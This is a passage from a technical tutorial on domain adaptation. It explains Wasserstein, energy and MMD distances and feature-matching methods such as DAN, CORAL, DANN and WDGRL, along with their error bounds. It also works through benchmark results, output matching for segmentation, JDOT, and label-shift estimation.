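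Sinkhorn's method keeps the transport plan but adds a penalty, with weight $\varepsilon$, for plans that differ from spreading every source point's mass evenly over the whole target sample. The penalised problem can be solved quickly by starting from a table with entries $\exp(-\|x_i-z_j\|/\varepsilon)$ and alternately rescaling its rows and columns until the totals are right. Each pass takes time of order $n^2$. Because the penalty blurs the plan, even two identical samples have a positive cost. The usual correction subtracts half the cost of transporting each sample to itself. The corrected value approaches the Wasserstein distance as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and half the energy distance as $\varepsilon$ grows and the plan becomes even. In the small example these limits are 2 and 1.5, and $\varepsilon$ determines where the corrected value falls between them.

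### Small batches

Neural networks train on minibatches, small random subsets of the data. Bellemare and colleagues prove that minimising the Wasserstein distance computed on each batch can give the wrong answer. For example, a model might try to learn the probability $\theta$ that a coin lands heads, when the true value is 0.3. The Wasserstein distance between two coins is the absolute difference between their probabilities of heads, so on a batch of five tosses with a share $\hat p$ of heads the loss is $|\hat p-\theta|$. The $\theta$ that minimises the average loss over many batches is the median of $\hat p$, which is 0.2. With batches of a single toss it is 0, which means the coin never lands heads. The error comes from the batch size, so training on more batches does not remove it.

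Energy distance and KL divergence do not have this fault. The energy distance between two coins is twice the squared difference in their probabilities, and the average of $2(\hat p-\theta)^2$ is smallest when $\theta$ is the mean of $\hat p$, which is 0.3 for any batch size. Bellemare and colleagues then trained networks to predict the year of a song from 90 audio features, changing only the loss. The Wasserstein loss gave significantly worse predictions, and the Cramér distance gave the lowest error, even when they scored the networks by Wasserstein loss.

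This advantage assumes that the model's own distribution is known exactly, as it is for the coin. In adaptation, both distributions are known only through samples. In a batch of $n$ target points, one in $n$ of the within-sample pairs is a point paired with itself, at distance 0. The term $-\mathbb{E}\|Z-Z'\|$, which favors spread-out target points, therefore gets only $(n-1)/n$ of its proper weight, and training pulls the points slightly too close together. In a batch of two, the term gets half its proper weight. The unbiased estimator restores the full weight.

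The most common remedy for high dimension is to compute the distance on a network's features instead of the raw inputs. Fifteen features are far easier to handle than a million pixels, and distances between features often reflect what an image shows better than distances between pixels do. But training can change the scale of the features. If the network halves every feature, Wasserstein and energy distance both halve, though the two hospitals' X-rays remain just as separable. A Gaussian MMD with the median heuristic does not change, because the kernel width halves too. Equal distributions of features also do not imply equal distributions of X-rays, because the network may have discarded the aspect in which they differ.

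### What unlabelled inputs cannot show

All the estimates so far use only the inputs, so they cannot detect a change in $P(Y\mid X)$, the distribution of the label given the input. Suppose the second hospital has the same kind of patients and the same scanner, but its doctors record pneumonia only when a laboratory test confirms it. The X-rays have the same distribution at both hospitals, so all three distances are zero. But some X-rays that would be labeled as pneumonia at the first hospital are not at the second, and a model from the first will be wrong about them. A larger sample of X-rays would not reveal the change, because it would only bring the estimated distances closer to zero.

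The change does show up in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. Suppose the inputs at both hospitals are 0 and 1. At the first hospital, input 0 has label 0 and input 1 has label 1. At the second, the labels are swapped. The input-label pairs are then (0, 0) and (1, 1) at the first hospital and (0, 1) and (1, 0) at the second. The Wasserstein distance is 0 between the inputs and 1 between the pairs. Computing the distance between the pairs requires diagnoses from the second hospital, and with those the modeller could measure the model's error there directly.

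## Adapting a network by matching its internal features

An online shop photographs a backpack against a plain background, and an office webcam records the same kind of backpack on a cluttered desk in worse light. A network trained on the shop's pictures makes more mistakes on the webcam's. One family of adaptation methods trains the network until its features have similar distributions on both sets of pictures. A classifier fitted to the features of the labelled shop pictures (the source) should then also be fairly accurate on those of the webcam pictures (the target).

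A standard benchmark for these methods is Office-31, a collection of 4,652 images in 31 categories. Its three domains are Amazon (pictures from the shop's website), Webcam, and DSLR (pictures from a digital SLR camera). Each ordered pair of domains is one task, which gives six tasks. In the task Amazon→Webcam, for example, the network trains on labelled Amazon pictures and unlabelled Webcam pictures.

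### One training step

Long, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*, built their Deep Adaptation Network (DAN) on AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, fc6 to fc8. They started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Earlier experiments had found that the first layers of such a network compute general features, while the last layers depend heavily on the training data and task. DAN therefore keeps the first three layers fixed, fine-tunes the next two, and adds an MMD penalty at each fully connected layer. The last layer, fc8, which outputs one score per category, is trained from scratch with a learning rate ten times that of the other trained layers.

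One training step goes as follows:

1. A batch of labelled source images and a batch of unlabelled target images pass through the same network.
2. The classification loss compares the predictions for the source images with their labels. The target images have no labels, so they do not contribute to this loss.
3. At each of fc6, fc7 and fc8, the program estimates $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ between the source features and the target features.
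4. The program multiplies the sum of the three estimates by a weight $\alpha$ and adds the classification loss. It then changes every trainable weight slightly in the direction that reduces the total.

Over many steps this minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(h(x_i),y_i\big)+\alpha\sum_{j=6}^{8}\mathrm{MMD}^2\big(S_j,T_j\big),$$

where $S_j$ and $T_j$ are the distributions of the source and target features at layer $j$.

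To keep each step cheap, DAN uses the fast MMD estimator described earlier, which takes two points from each sample. For source features $s_1,s_2$ and target features $t_1,t_2$ it computes

$$g=k(s_1,s_2)+k(t_1,t_2)-k(s_1,t_2)-k(s_2,t_1)$$

and averages $g$ over the batch. Suppose that a layer has a single feature, with values 0 and 1 on two source images and 2 and 3 on two target images. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, $g$ is 0.60. Its gradient pulls the source value 1 and the target value 2 towards each other, each with a strength of 1.21. It also pushes the values 0 and 3 outwards with a strength of 0.57, because each is close to another image from its own domain, and similarity within a domain raises the penalty. On balance the two domain means approach each other. The network cannot move the four values independently, though. It can only change the weights that produce them, and those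 weights also affect the classification loss.

DAN reduces the problem of vanishing gradients between distant domains by combining 33 Gaussian kernels, with widths from 1/16 to 16 times the median-heuristic width. Training regularly updates the kernel weights to make the estimated MMD large relative to its sampling variability. It therefore alternates between finding a kernel that separates the two domains well and changing the features so that this kernel separates them less well.

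The weight $\alpha$ is harder to set, because the modeller has no target labels for comparing candidate values. Long and colleagues set aside some labelled source images and unlabelled target images, and used them to check the classifier's error on the source and the error of a second classifier trained to tell the two domains apart. On Amazon→Webcam, target accuracy rose and then fell as they increased $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 2.

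### Replacing the penalty

The other methods keep the classification loss and the shared network, and change how they measure the difference between the features.

Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, compare covariances. If $C_S$ and $C_T$ are the covariance matrices of $d$ features in the source and target batches, their penalty is

$$\frac{1}{4d^2}\,\|C_S-C_T\|_F^2,$$

the sum of the squared differences between matching entries, divided by $4d^2$. They apply it to fc8, where $d=31$, and choose its weight so that the penalty and the classification loss are about equal by the end of training. The penalty would be useless alone, because a network that gave every image the same features would reduce it to zero. But without the penalty, the covariances in their Amazon→Webcam experiment ended up at least 100 times further apart.

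This penalty does not include the means. In the small example, the source values 0 and 1 and the target values 2 and 3 have the same variance, so the CORAL penalty is zero and does not move them closer together. It would still be zero if the target values were 12 and 13. Sun and Saenko describe their loss as similar to MMD with a polynomial kernel, but a polynomial kernel of degree two compares means as well as covariances. They also call it more powerful than Deep Domain Confusion (DDC), a 2014 network that, by their account, aligns only means. This is true when the domains differ in their covariances, but not when they differ only in their means. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges the related limitation that CORAL may miss structure beyond second-order statistics.

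The domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) has no formula for the distance. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, attach a second classifier to the features and train it to predict whether an image comes from the source or the target. If $L_y$ is the classification loss and $L_d$ is the loss of this domain classifier, training looks for a balance point of

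$$\min_{\text{features, labels}}\;\max_{\text{domain classifier}}\;\big(L_y-\alpha L_d\big).$$

Training adjusts the domain classifier's weights to lower $L_d$, and the feature extractor's weights to lower $L_y$ and raise $L_d$. Ordinary training software moves all weights in the direction that lowers a loss, so Ganin and colleagues put a gradient reversal layer between the features and the domain classifier to get both effects in one pass. The layer passes features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back.

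For example, suppose the domain classifier gives an image with feature value $f$ a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2(f-1.5)})$ of being from the target. A target image with $f=2$ then has a probability of 0.73. Ordinary training would increase $f$, with a gradient of magnitude 0.54, to make the domain easier to recognise. After the reversal, the same gradient reduces $f$, which moves the image's feature towards the source.

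Early in training the domain classifier is poor and its gradient is mostly noise, so Ganin and colleagues phase it in. If $p$ is the fraction of training completed, the weight on the reversed gradient is

$$\alpha_p=\frac{2}{1+e^{-10p}}-1,$$

which is 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 at the halfway point. The domain classifier itself trains at full strength throughout.

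The domain classifier can also become so accurate that its gradient nearly vanishes. If the target values are 12 and 13 and the classifier has moved its boundary to 6.5 with the same steepness, the gradient at 12 is only 0.00003. The features then hardly move, although the domains are far apart. Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017) address this problem in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*. Their method, WDGRL, replaces the domain classifier with a critic, a small network that gives each feature vector a score instead of a probability. The penalty is the critic's average score on source features minus its average on target features. If the critic maximises this gap and its slope never exceeds 1, the gap is the Wasserstein-1 distance, whose gradient does not fade as the domains move apart.

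Shen and colleagues enforce the slope limit by adding a second term to the critic's objective. This term penalises slopes other than 1 at the source and target features and at random points on the lines between them. Each training step updates the critic five times, then updates the feature extractor and label classifier once without the slope term. Five updates may not be enough to find the best critic, and a suboptimal critic that respects the slope limit underestimates the distance. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that WDGRL takes longer than DANN, and that MMD and CORAL need less computation.

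DAN could easily use energy distance, with negative distance as the kernel. In the small example, $g$ would then be 2, and the gradient would pull the values 1 and 2 together with a strength of 2 and leave 0 and 3 in place. Long and colleagues mention energy distance as the other main class of two-sample statistic, but they chose MMD. CORAL, DANN and WDGRL do not use energy distance either. Von Kügelgen and colleagues train networks with a closely related score, but those networks generate cell measurements and do not align a classifier's features.

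### The bound behind the methods

The usual justification for matching features is an upper bound on the target error from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For every classifier $h$ in a class $\mathcal H$,

$$R_T(h)\;\le\;R_S(h)+\tfrac12 D(S,T)+\lambda+\text{a sampling term}.$$

The sampling term allows for the fact that the modeller estimates the divergence $D$ from finite samples. As Kouw and Loog (2019), in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, write it, the divergence compares how often two classifiers disagree in the two domains:

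$$D(S,T)=2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\Big|\Pr_S[h(X)\ne h'(X)]-\Pr_T[h(X)\ne h'(X)]\Big|.$$

The remaining term, $\lambda$, is the smallest value of $R_S(h)+R_T(h)$ that any single classifier in $\mathcal H$ achieves.

Apart from the sampling term, the proof is short. Let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves $\lambda$. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree, so $R_T(h)$ is at most $R_T(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement on the target. By the definition of $D$, that rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the source by at most $\tfrac12D$. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most $R_S(h)+R_S(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, because $R_S(h^*)+R_T(h^*)=\lambda$.

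For example, suppose that a classifier has an error of 5% on the source, that the rate at which any two classifiers disagree differs by at most 10 percentage points between the domains, and that $\lambda$ is 8%. With unlimited data, the target error is then at most 23%.

The modeller can estimate the source error from labelled source images and the divergence from unlabelled images, and can calculate the sampling term. But $\lambda$ depends on target labels, so it can't be measured in unsupervised adaptation. If the source and target have the same inputs but opposite labels, like the two targets in the earlier impossibility argument, then the divergence is zero but $\lambda=1$, which makes the bound useless. For a network, $\lambda$ also depends on the features, so training that reduces the divergence can increase $\lambda$ without the increase showing up in the loss.

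DANN follows the theory most directly. Ganin and colleagues use an older form of the bound, from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, with a different divergence:

$$D_{\mathcal H}(S,T)=2\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\Big|\Pr_S[h(X)=1]-\Pr_T[h(X)=1]\Big|.$$

This is the H-divergence, which uses one classifier instead of a pair and appears in the bound without the factor of 1/2. To approximate it, one trains a domain classifier and computes $2(1-2\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is its error rate on held-out examples. The result is 0 if the classifier does no better than guessing and 2 if it is always right. Zech and colleagues' hospital classifier for X-rays was almost never wrong, so it would give a value just under 2.

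The two divergences can differ. Suppose that all source features are at 0, half the target features are at −1 and the other half are at 1, and $\mathcal H$ contains only rules with a single threshold. The best domain classifier in $\mathcal H$ is wrong 25% of the time, which gives an H-divergence of 1. But two threshold rules can disagree exactly on the interval between −0.5 and 0.5, which contains all of the source and none of the target, so $D$ is 2. A domain classifier that is too simple therefore makes the domains seem closer than they are. Ganin and colleagues require the domain classifier to be at least as flexible as the label classifier, and measuring $D$ requires even more flexibility.

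WDGRL has a bound of its own. Shen and colleagues assume that both domains have the same labelling function and that a classifier's output changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance in its input. They then prove that

$$R_T(h)\le R_S(h)+2K\,W_1(S,T)+\lambda.$$

If the network halves every feature, $W_1$ halves, but a label classifier that doubles its weights to make the same predictions doubles $K$. The product of $K$ and $W_1$ is unchanged, and so is the bound. A falling Wasserstein penalty is therefore evidence of progress only if the classifier's weights do not grow to compensate. Shen and colleagues reply that modellers usually regularise these weights, which limits $K$.

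None of these bounds guarantees much for a dataset like Office-31. In the version that Ganin and colleagues use, one of the sampling terms is

$$4\sqrt{\frac1n\Big(v\log\frac{2n}{v}+\log\frac4\delta\Big)},$$

where $n$ is the number of images from each domain, $1-\delta$ is the confidence level and $v$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible $\mathcal H$ is. Their network has 256 features just before its output layer, and a linear two-class classifier on 256 features has $v=257$. With 2,817 images from each domain, the size of the largest in Office-31, this term is 2.1 at 95% confidence. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 4.3 million images from each domain. The theorem also treats the features as fixed in advance, but here the network learns them from the same images.

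So the theory mainly suggests which quantities to reduce, and experiments do not always support those suggestions. Long and colleagues estimated the divergence between Amazon and Webcam images by training classifiers to tell them apart, using raw inputs, the features of an unadapted network, or DAN's features. The estimated divergence was smaller with DAN's features than with the unadapted network's, as intended. But it was larger with either set of features than with the raw inputs, although deep features are far better for recognising objects. A representation can make the domains easier to tell apart and still lower the target error, if it reduces the source error or $\lambda$ by enough.

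### Results on Office-31

These are the original accuracies (%) on Office-31 for networks that all started from AlexNet with ImageNet weights. A, W and D stand for Amazon, Webcam and DSLR.

| Network | A→W | D→W | W→D | A→D | D→A | W→A | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 61.6 | 95.4 | 99.0 | 63.8 | 51.1 | 49.8 | 70.1 |
| DDC | 61.8 | 95.0 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 52.1 | 52.2 | 70.6 |
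| DAN, penalty on fc8 only | 63.8 | 94.6 | 98.8 | 65.8 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 71.3 |
| DAN | 68.5 | 96.0 | 99.0 | 67.0 | 54.0 | 53.1 | 72.9 |
| Deep CORAL | 66.4 | 95.7 | 99.2 | 66.8 | 52.8 | 51.5 | 72.1 |

DAN's average gain over no adaptation is 2.8 points, which removes about 9% of the errors. The gain is 6.9 points from Amazon to Webcam and zero from Webcam to DSLR, where the unadapted network was already 99% accurate. Using several layers and using several kernels both contributed. A version of DAN with one kernel and all three layers averaged 71.5% accuracy, and a version with many kernels and one layer averaged 71.3%. Long and colleagues also tested a network that used the unlabelled target images in ordinary semi-supervised learning, without matching the domains. It averaged 69.5%, slightly worse than no adaptation.

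Sun and Saenko reported that Deep CORAL had the best average of the methods they compared, 72.1%. However, they used a version of DAN with a penalty on fc8 only, to match their own use of fc8. The full DAN averaged 72.9%. Results for older methods also differ greatly between the two papers. Long and colleagues reported an average of 27.8% for Geodesic Flow Kernel, which links the domains through intermediate subspaces. Sun and Saenko applied it to features from a fine-tuned AlexNet and reported 63.4%. Much of the apparent advantage of deep adaptation over older methods therefore probably came from better features rather than better matching.

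Ganin and colleagues tested DANN on three of the tasks. It raised accuracy from 64.2% to 73.0% on Amazon→Webcam, from 96.1% to 96.4% on DSLR→Webcam and from 97.8% to 99.2% on Webcam→DSLR. It beat DAN on all three, though its unadapted baseline on Amazon→Webcam was 2.6 points higher than the one in the table. Target accuracy declined slightly late in training on all three tasks while source accuracy was still improving, so a modeller without target labels would have trouble knowing when to stop.

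A different comparison gave almost the opposite ranking. Shen and colleagues used Office-Caltech, which has the ten categories that Office-31 shares with another image collection. They kept AlexNet's fc7 features fixed and trained only a small network on top of them. Average accuracy over 12 tasks was 85.4% without adaptation, 87.7% with DANN, 90.8% with CORAL, 92.0% with MMD and 92.7% with WDGRL. WDGRL's lead over MMD is small for a dataset whose DSLR domain has only 157 images, and the paper gives no standard errors.

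The results of Shen and colleagues also call for caution because they searched over many settings and reported the best result for each method. If they judged "best" by target accuracy, nobody without target labels could reliably get the same results. In tests by Long and colleagues on six of these tasks, DAN averaged 87.3%. The plain MMD penalty of Shen and colleagues averaged 90.2% on the same six, although the two papers' unadapted networks scored within a point of each other. This suggests the choice of settings can matter as much as the choice of distance.

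A few labelled target images can improve accuracy more than feature matching does. In a separate experiment with fewer source images, Long and colleagues gave DAN three labelled target images per category, 93 in all. Its accuracy on Amazon→Webcam rose from 66.0% to 85.7%, a much larger gain than any matching penalty achieved on that task. The labels also reduced DAN's average lead over DDC from 3.7 points to 1.2. Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues analyse this combination of a large but inaccurate source dataset and a small but accurate target one, and give bounds for training on a weighted mix of the two.

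The Office-31 results also come from an easier problem than the one a hospital would face. Researchers adapted networks to all of the unlabelled target images, then measured accuracy on those same images. A hospital that adapted a model to last year's X-rays would want to know its accuracy on next year's. Kouw and Loog distinguish labelling the target examples used for adaptation from predicting the labels of new ones.

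### Pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch

ImageNet pretraining gives a network useful features from a large set of labelled photographs. An unadapted AlexNet with these weights averages 70.1% accuracy on Office-31, so most of the final accuracy does not come from matching. Ganin and colleagues considered pretraining necessary because Office-31 is too small to train a deep network from scratch. On larger datasets of digits and traffic signs, they trained from scratch and compared DANN with a network trained on labelled target images.

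| Source → target | No adaptation | DANN | Trained on labelled target | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits → the same digits on photo backgrounds | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% | 56% |
| Synthetic numbers → photographed house numbers | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% | 80% |
| Photographed house numbers → MNIST digits | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% | 43% |
| Synthetic traffic signs → real ones | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% | 46% |

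(The paper gives 52.9% for the first share, but its accuracies imply 56%.) These gains, of 4 to 24 points, are mostly larger than those on Office-31. This doesn't prove that matching works better without pretraining, because the datasets differ in many other ways. Pretraining plausibly removes some of the difference between domains before adaptation begins, since ImageNet photographs have varied backgrounds and plain white-on-black digits have none.

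Training from scratch does not ensure a large gain either. DANN did not help when adapting from MNIST to house numbers, where accuracy stayed at about 25%, though it worked well in the opposite direction. Ganin and colleagues point out that the house numbers dataset is more varied, and that a network trained on it already produced overlapping features for the two domains. After training on MNIST, the features of the two domains were strongly separated.

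Shen and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on word counts from Amazon product reviews. The networks had to tell positive from negative reviews of one type of product, such as kitchen appliances, after training on reviews of another, such as books. Average accuracy was 77.8% without adaptation and between 80.7% and 82.4% with the four penalties. CORAL was more accurate than MMD on the reviews but less accurate on Office-Caltech. Shen and colleagues suggest that this is because estimating covariances requires large samples, and some Office-Caltech domains have only a few hundred images.

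AlexNet dates from 2012, and its results are a poor guide to how much matching would add to a newer network. *Deep Transfer Learning with Joint Adaptation Networks* (2016) and *Multi-Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2018) tested DAN with both AlexNet and the deeper ResNet. A stronger pretrained network usually makes fewer errors on the target domain before any adaptation, which leaves fewer for matching to correct. The fair baseline for a matching penalty is therefore the same pretrained network, fine-tuned on the same source data with the penalty weight set to zero.

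## Adapting by matching predictions

The last layer of a classifier turns its features into a prediction, usually one probability per class. An adaptation method can compare the two domains' predictions instead of their inner-layer features. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, the predictions do too, because the network computes them from the features. The reverse does not hold, so matching predictions is a weaker requirement. The two approaches overlap, since DAN and Deep CORAL already penalize differences between the domains at fc8, whose outputs are class scores.

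When a classifier gives each image one label, the distribution of its predictions shows little more than how common each class is. Forcing that distribution to match across domains makes sense only if each class is equally common in both domains. If not, the modeller can still use the predictions to estimate the new class proportions. Matching is easier to justify when each prediction is itself an image.

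### Street scenes from a computer game

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, car or person, to every pixel of an image. Labelling photographs this way is slow, but labelling images from a computer game can be partly automated. Tsai, Hung and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Adapt Structured Output Space for Semantic Segmentation*, used GTA5 as the source. It contains 24,966 labelled images from a game whose city is based on Los Angeles. The target was Cityscapes, which contains photographs of real streets. They adapted the network to 2,975 of these photographs without using their labels and tested it on 500 others, a stricter procedure than in the Office-31 experiments.

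The game and the photographs differ in colour, texture and light, but their correct label maps look much alike, with sky at the top, road at the bottom and sidewalks beside the road. Tsai and colleagues therefore assume that label maps have similar distributions in the two domains. They also argue that features are harder to match than outputs because features have many dimensions and encode appearance as well as layout. The output has only 19 numbers per pixel, one for each class.

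Each training step has four parts:

1. A game image passes through the segmentation network, and the program compares the predicted map with the true labels.
2. A photograph passes through the same network, which produces a map of class probabilities.
3. A discriminator, a small convolutional network, takes each map and estimates, position by position, the probability that it came from a game image.
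4. The program updates the discriminator to tell the two kinds of map apart, and updates the segmentation network to make the maps of photographs look like those of game images.

If $D_{p}$ is the discriminator's estimate at position $p$ of a photograph's map, the segmentation network minimises

$$L_{\text{seg}}(\text{game image})\;-\;\alpha\sum_{p}\log D_{p}(\text{map of the photograph}),$$

with $\alpha=0.001$. For example, a network trained only on the game might label pale tarmac as sky. The resulting map has sky at the bottom, which is rare in the game's maps, so the discriminator gives that area a low probability and the second term becomes large. Its gradient passes back through the whole network, so the features change too. A second version of the method adds another prediction layer and discriminator at an earlier stage, where the gradient from the final output may have little effect.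 The discriminators are unnecessary after training, so adaptation does not slow the finished model.

The usual score for a class is its intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels that belong to the class in both the prediction and the truth, divided by the number that belong to it in either. These are the scores (%) on Cityscapes for a ResNet-101 network pretrained on ImageNet.

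| Training | Mean of 19 classes | Road | Sidewalk | Car | Traffic sign | Train | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 36.6 | 75.8 | 16.8 | 49.9 | 20.1 | 6.5 | 36.0 |
| Feature matching | 39.3 | 83.7 | 27.6 | 72.9 | 27.4 | 8.3 | 23.0 |
| Output matching, one level | 41.4 | 86.5 | 25.9 | 76.3 | 21.8 | 7.2 | 32.5 |
| Output matching, two levels | 42.4 | 86.5 | 36.0 | 73.7 | 14.8 | 3.9 | 28.1 |

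The same network reached 65.1% when it trained on labelled Cityscapes images, so the best version in the table closed about a fifth of the gap. That version lowered the scores for poles, traffic signs, trains and bicycles. Tsai and colleagues explain that small objects such as poles and signs easily merge with the background. A least-squares form of the adversarial loss raised the mean to 44.1%, but the score for bicycles fell to 16.9% and for trains to 0.2%, both lower than without adaptation.

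With each method at its best setting, single-level output matching beat feature matching by 2.1 points, but it was also much less sensitive to $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ went from 0.0005 to 0.004, output matching stayed between 40.1% and 41.4%. Feature matching ranged from 32.8% to 39.3%, and three of its four settings were worse than no adaptation. The lower sensitivity is probably the stronger argument for output matching, because a modeller without target labels has no reliable way to find the best $\alpha$.

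The gains were smaller when adapting between real cities. With Cityscapes as the source and Rome, Rio, Tokyo or Taipei as the target, two-level output matching added 2.2 to 3.4 points, and feature matching added 0.1 to 1.5. The choice of source data mattered at least as much as the method. A network trained on Synscapes, a more photorealistic synthetic dataset, scored 45.3% on Cityscapes without adaptation, more than any adapted GTA5 network in the paper. All these scores date from 2018, so they are useful for comparing methods on the same network but not for judging how well networks segment street scenes in 2026.

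The method needs labelled source images, unlabelled target images and true label maps that are similarly distributed in both domains. If the target city has far fewer cars than the game, the discriminator can detect the difference, and the penalty then rewards the network for labelling other things as cars. Exact matching makes some error unavoidable in such a case, as *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) proves for feature matching. Even when the distributions are identical, the discriminator receives only the label map, not the photograph, so it can't detect a plausible map that belongs to a different street. Only the classification loss on the source and the use of one network for both domains work against such errors.

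### Matching inputs and labels together

One remedy is to match predictions jointly with the inputs that produced them. Courty, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *Joint distribution optimal transportation for domain adaptation*, do this with a transport plan like the one behind Wasserstein distance. Moving a labelled source example $(x_i,y_i)$ onto a target input $z_j$ costs

$$\alpha\,\|x_i-z_j\|^2+\ell\big(h(z_j),y_i\big).$$

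The first term is the distance between the inputs, and the second is the disagreement between the source label and the classifier's prediction for the target input. The method, JDOT, looks for the plan and classifier $h$ that together minimize the average cost. It alternates between finding the best plan for the current $h$ and retraining $h$ on the target inputs, using the source labels that the plan matches to them.

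The earlier source values 0 and 1 have labels 0 and 1, and the target values are 2 and 3. A classifier with its threshold at 0.5 labels both target values 1. Sending 0 to 2 and 1 to 3 has an average cost of $4\alpha+0.5$, and the opposite pairing has an average cost of $5\alpha+0.5$, so the optimal plan uses the first. Retraining then gives 2 the label 0 and 3 the label 1, which moves the threshold to 2.5 and reduces the average cost to $4\alpha$.

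The distance term is essential because with $\alpha=0$, any classifier whose predictions have the same class proportions as the source labels has a cost of zero, even if it assigns the labels at random. In a toy problem with three classes, Courty and colleagues found that a small $\alpha$ reduced accuracy and a large one improved it, but intermediate values worked best.

They also prove a bound on the target error. In the notation used so far, it has the form

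$$R_T(h)\;\le\;W_1\big(\hat S,\hat T_h\big)+\lambda^{*}+kM\varphi+\text{a sampling term}.$$

Here $\hat S$ is the labelled source sample, $\hat T_h$ is the target sample with predictions in place of labels, and $W_1$ uses the joint cost. The theorem compares $h$ with the best classifier that rarely gives very different outputs to nearby inputs that the transport plan pairs. The term $\lambda^{*}$ is that classifier's combined error on the two domains, and $\varphi$ limits how often its outputs differ this much. The constants $k$ and $M$ depend on the loss and the range of outputs. Training reduces only the first term, and measuring $\lambda^{*}$ requires target labels. The sampling term shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, which is hard to reconcile with the slow convergence of estimated Wasserstein distances in high dimensions.

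JDOT can make a classifier less accurate on the target, even as its cost falls, if the plan pairs examples from different classes. Suppose the true labels in the small example are 1 at the value 2 and 0 at the value 3. The original classifier got one of the two right, and the adapted classifier gets both wrong, although the cost has fallen by 0.5. Mismatched pairs also arise when the class proportions differ between source and target, because the plan must move all the source mass. If half the source but only a fifth of the target is positive, the plan has to carry positive labels to some negative target examples.

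On the ten categories of Office-Caltech, JDOT averaged 89.0% accuracy, against 83.9% without adaptation and 87.0% for an earlier transport method that ignored the predictions, though the difference between the two transport methods was not statistically significant. On Amazon reviews, JDOT averaged 78.7% and DANN 76.3%. The largest gain was in locating a device in a hallway from wifi signals when the device changed between training and testing. JDOT put more than 98% of positions within six metres of the true location, at least ten points above every other method, even though the other methods' settings were chosen with a few target labels.

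JDOT compares raw inputs and needs a transport plan over the entire dataset, so it isn't suited to images or large samples. *DeepJDOT* (Damodaran, Kellenberger and colleagues, 2018) applies the same cost to a network's features and computes a new plan for each batch. It also keeps the classification loss on the source. These are its accuracies (%) on digits, where USPS is another set of handwritten digits.

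| Network | USPS → MNIST | House numbers → MNIST | MNIST → MNIST on photo backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 59.6 | 60.7 | 60.8 |
| DANN | 90.0 | 70.8 | 75.4 |
| Joint cost on raw pixels | 90.5 | 67.6 | 66.7 |
| DeepJDOT | 96.4 | 96.7 | 92.4 |
| Trained on labelled target | 98.7 | 98.7 | 96.8 |

The contribution of the predictions is clearest in an experiment where Damodaran and colleagues removed the label term and kept only feature transport and the source loss. Accuracy fell by 0.9 points on USPS→MNIST and by 10.1 points on the digits with photo backgrounds. Removing the source loss instead lowered accuracy by 10.0 and 18.8 points, so JDOT's transport cost was not enough by itself. Adaptation also reduced accuracy on the source. The network adapted from house numbers to MNIST was only 75.7% accurate on house numbers, even though the source loss was meant to prevent such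 a decline. In a harder test, with synthetic objects as the source and photographs as the target, mean accuracy over 12 classes rose from 28.0% to 66.9%, but accuracy on cars fell from 94.7% to 87.3%.

The digit experiments suit the method because each source batch had exactly 50 images of every digit, and the ten digits are about equally common in MNIST, the target dataset in all three tasks. But each target batch of 500 was random, and chance differences in digit counts alone force the plan to match about 5% of the batch's images with a source image of another digit. In a batch of 50 the share would be about 17%, which is one reason to use large batches.

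Kepplinger and Vidyashankar (2026) also use a reference distribution of real target inputs paired with substitute labels, but they guard against nearby distributions instead of assuming the reference is correct.

### Estimating the new class proportions

A pneumonia model trained in summer should flag more patients in winter, because pneumonia is more common then. Forcing the winter predictions to match the summer ones would hide the rise in cases. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) introduces black box shift estimation (BBSE), which uses the change in predictions to estimate how common the disease has become. BBSE works with any classifier and does not need access to its features.

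Suppose that a classifier flags 90% of positive cases and 20% of negative ones, and that half of the source cases are positive. It then flags 55% of the source. On the unlabelled target sample it flags only 34%. If a share $\pi$ of the target is positive and the two rates have not changed,

$$0.34=0.90\,\pi+0.20\,(1-\pi),\qquad \pi=\frac{0.34-0.20}{0.70}=0.20.$$

So positives make up 20% of the target, down from 50% of the source, and negatives make up 80%, up from 50%. The training weights are therefore $0.20/0.50=0.4$ for positives and $0.80/0.50=1.6$ for negatives, and the modeller retrains on the source data with these weights. A penalty on the difference in outputs would instead push the flagged share of the target from 34% towards 55%, although only 20% of target cases are positive.

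We can also multiply the classifier's source errors by the weights to get its target error without any target labels. This gives $0.4\times5\%+1.6\times10\%=18\%$, up from 15% at the source. We can use the weights to adjust individual predictions too. A case with a 60% chance of being positive at the source has odds of 1.5. At the target, its odds are $1.5\times0.4/1.6=0.375$, a 27% chance, so the best prediction switches from positive to negative.

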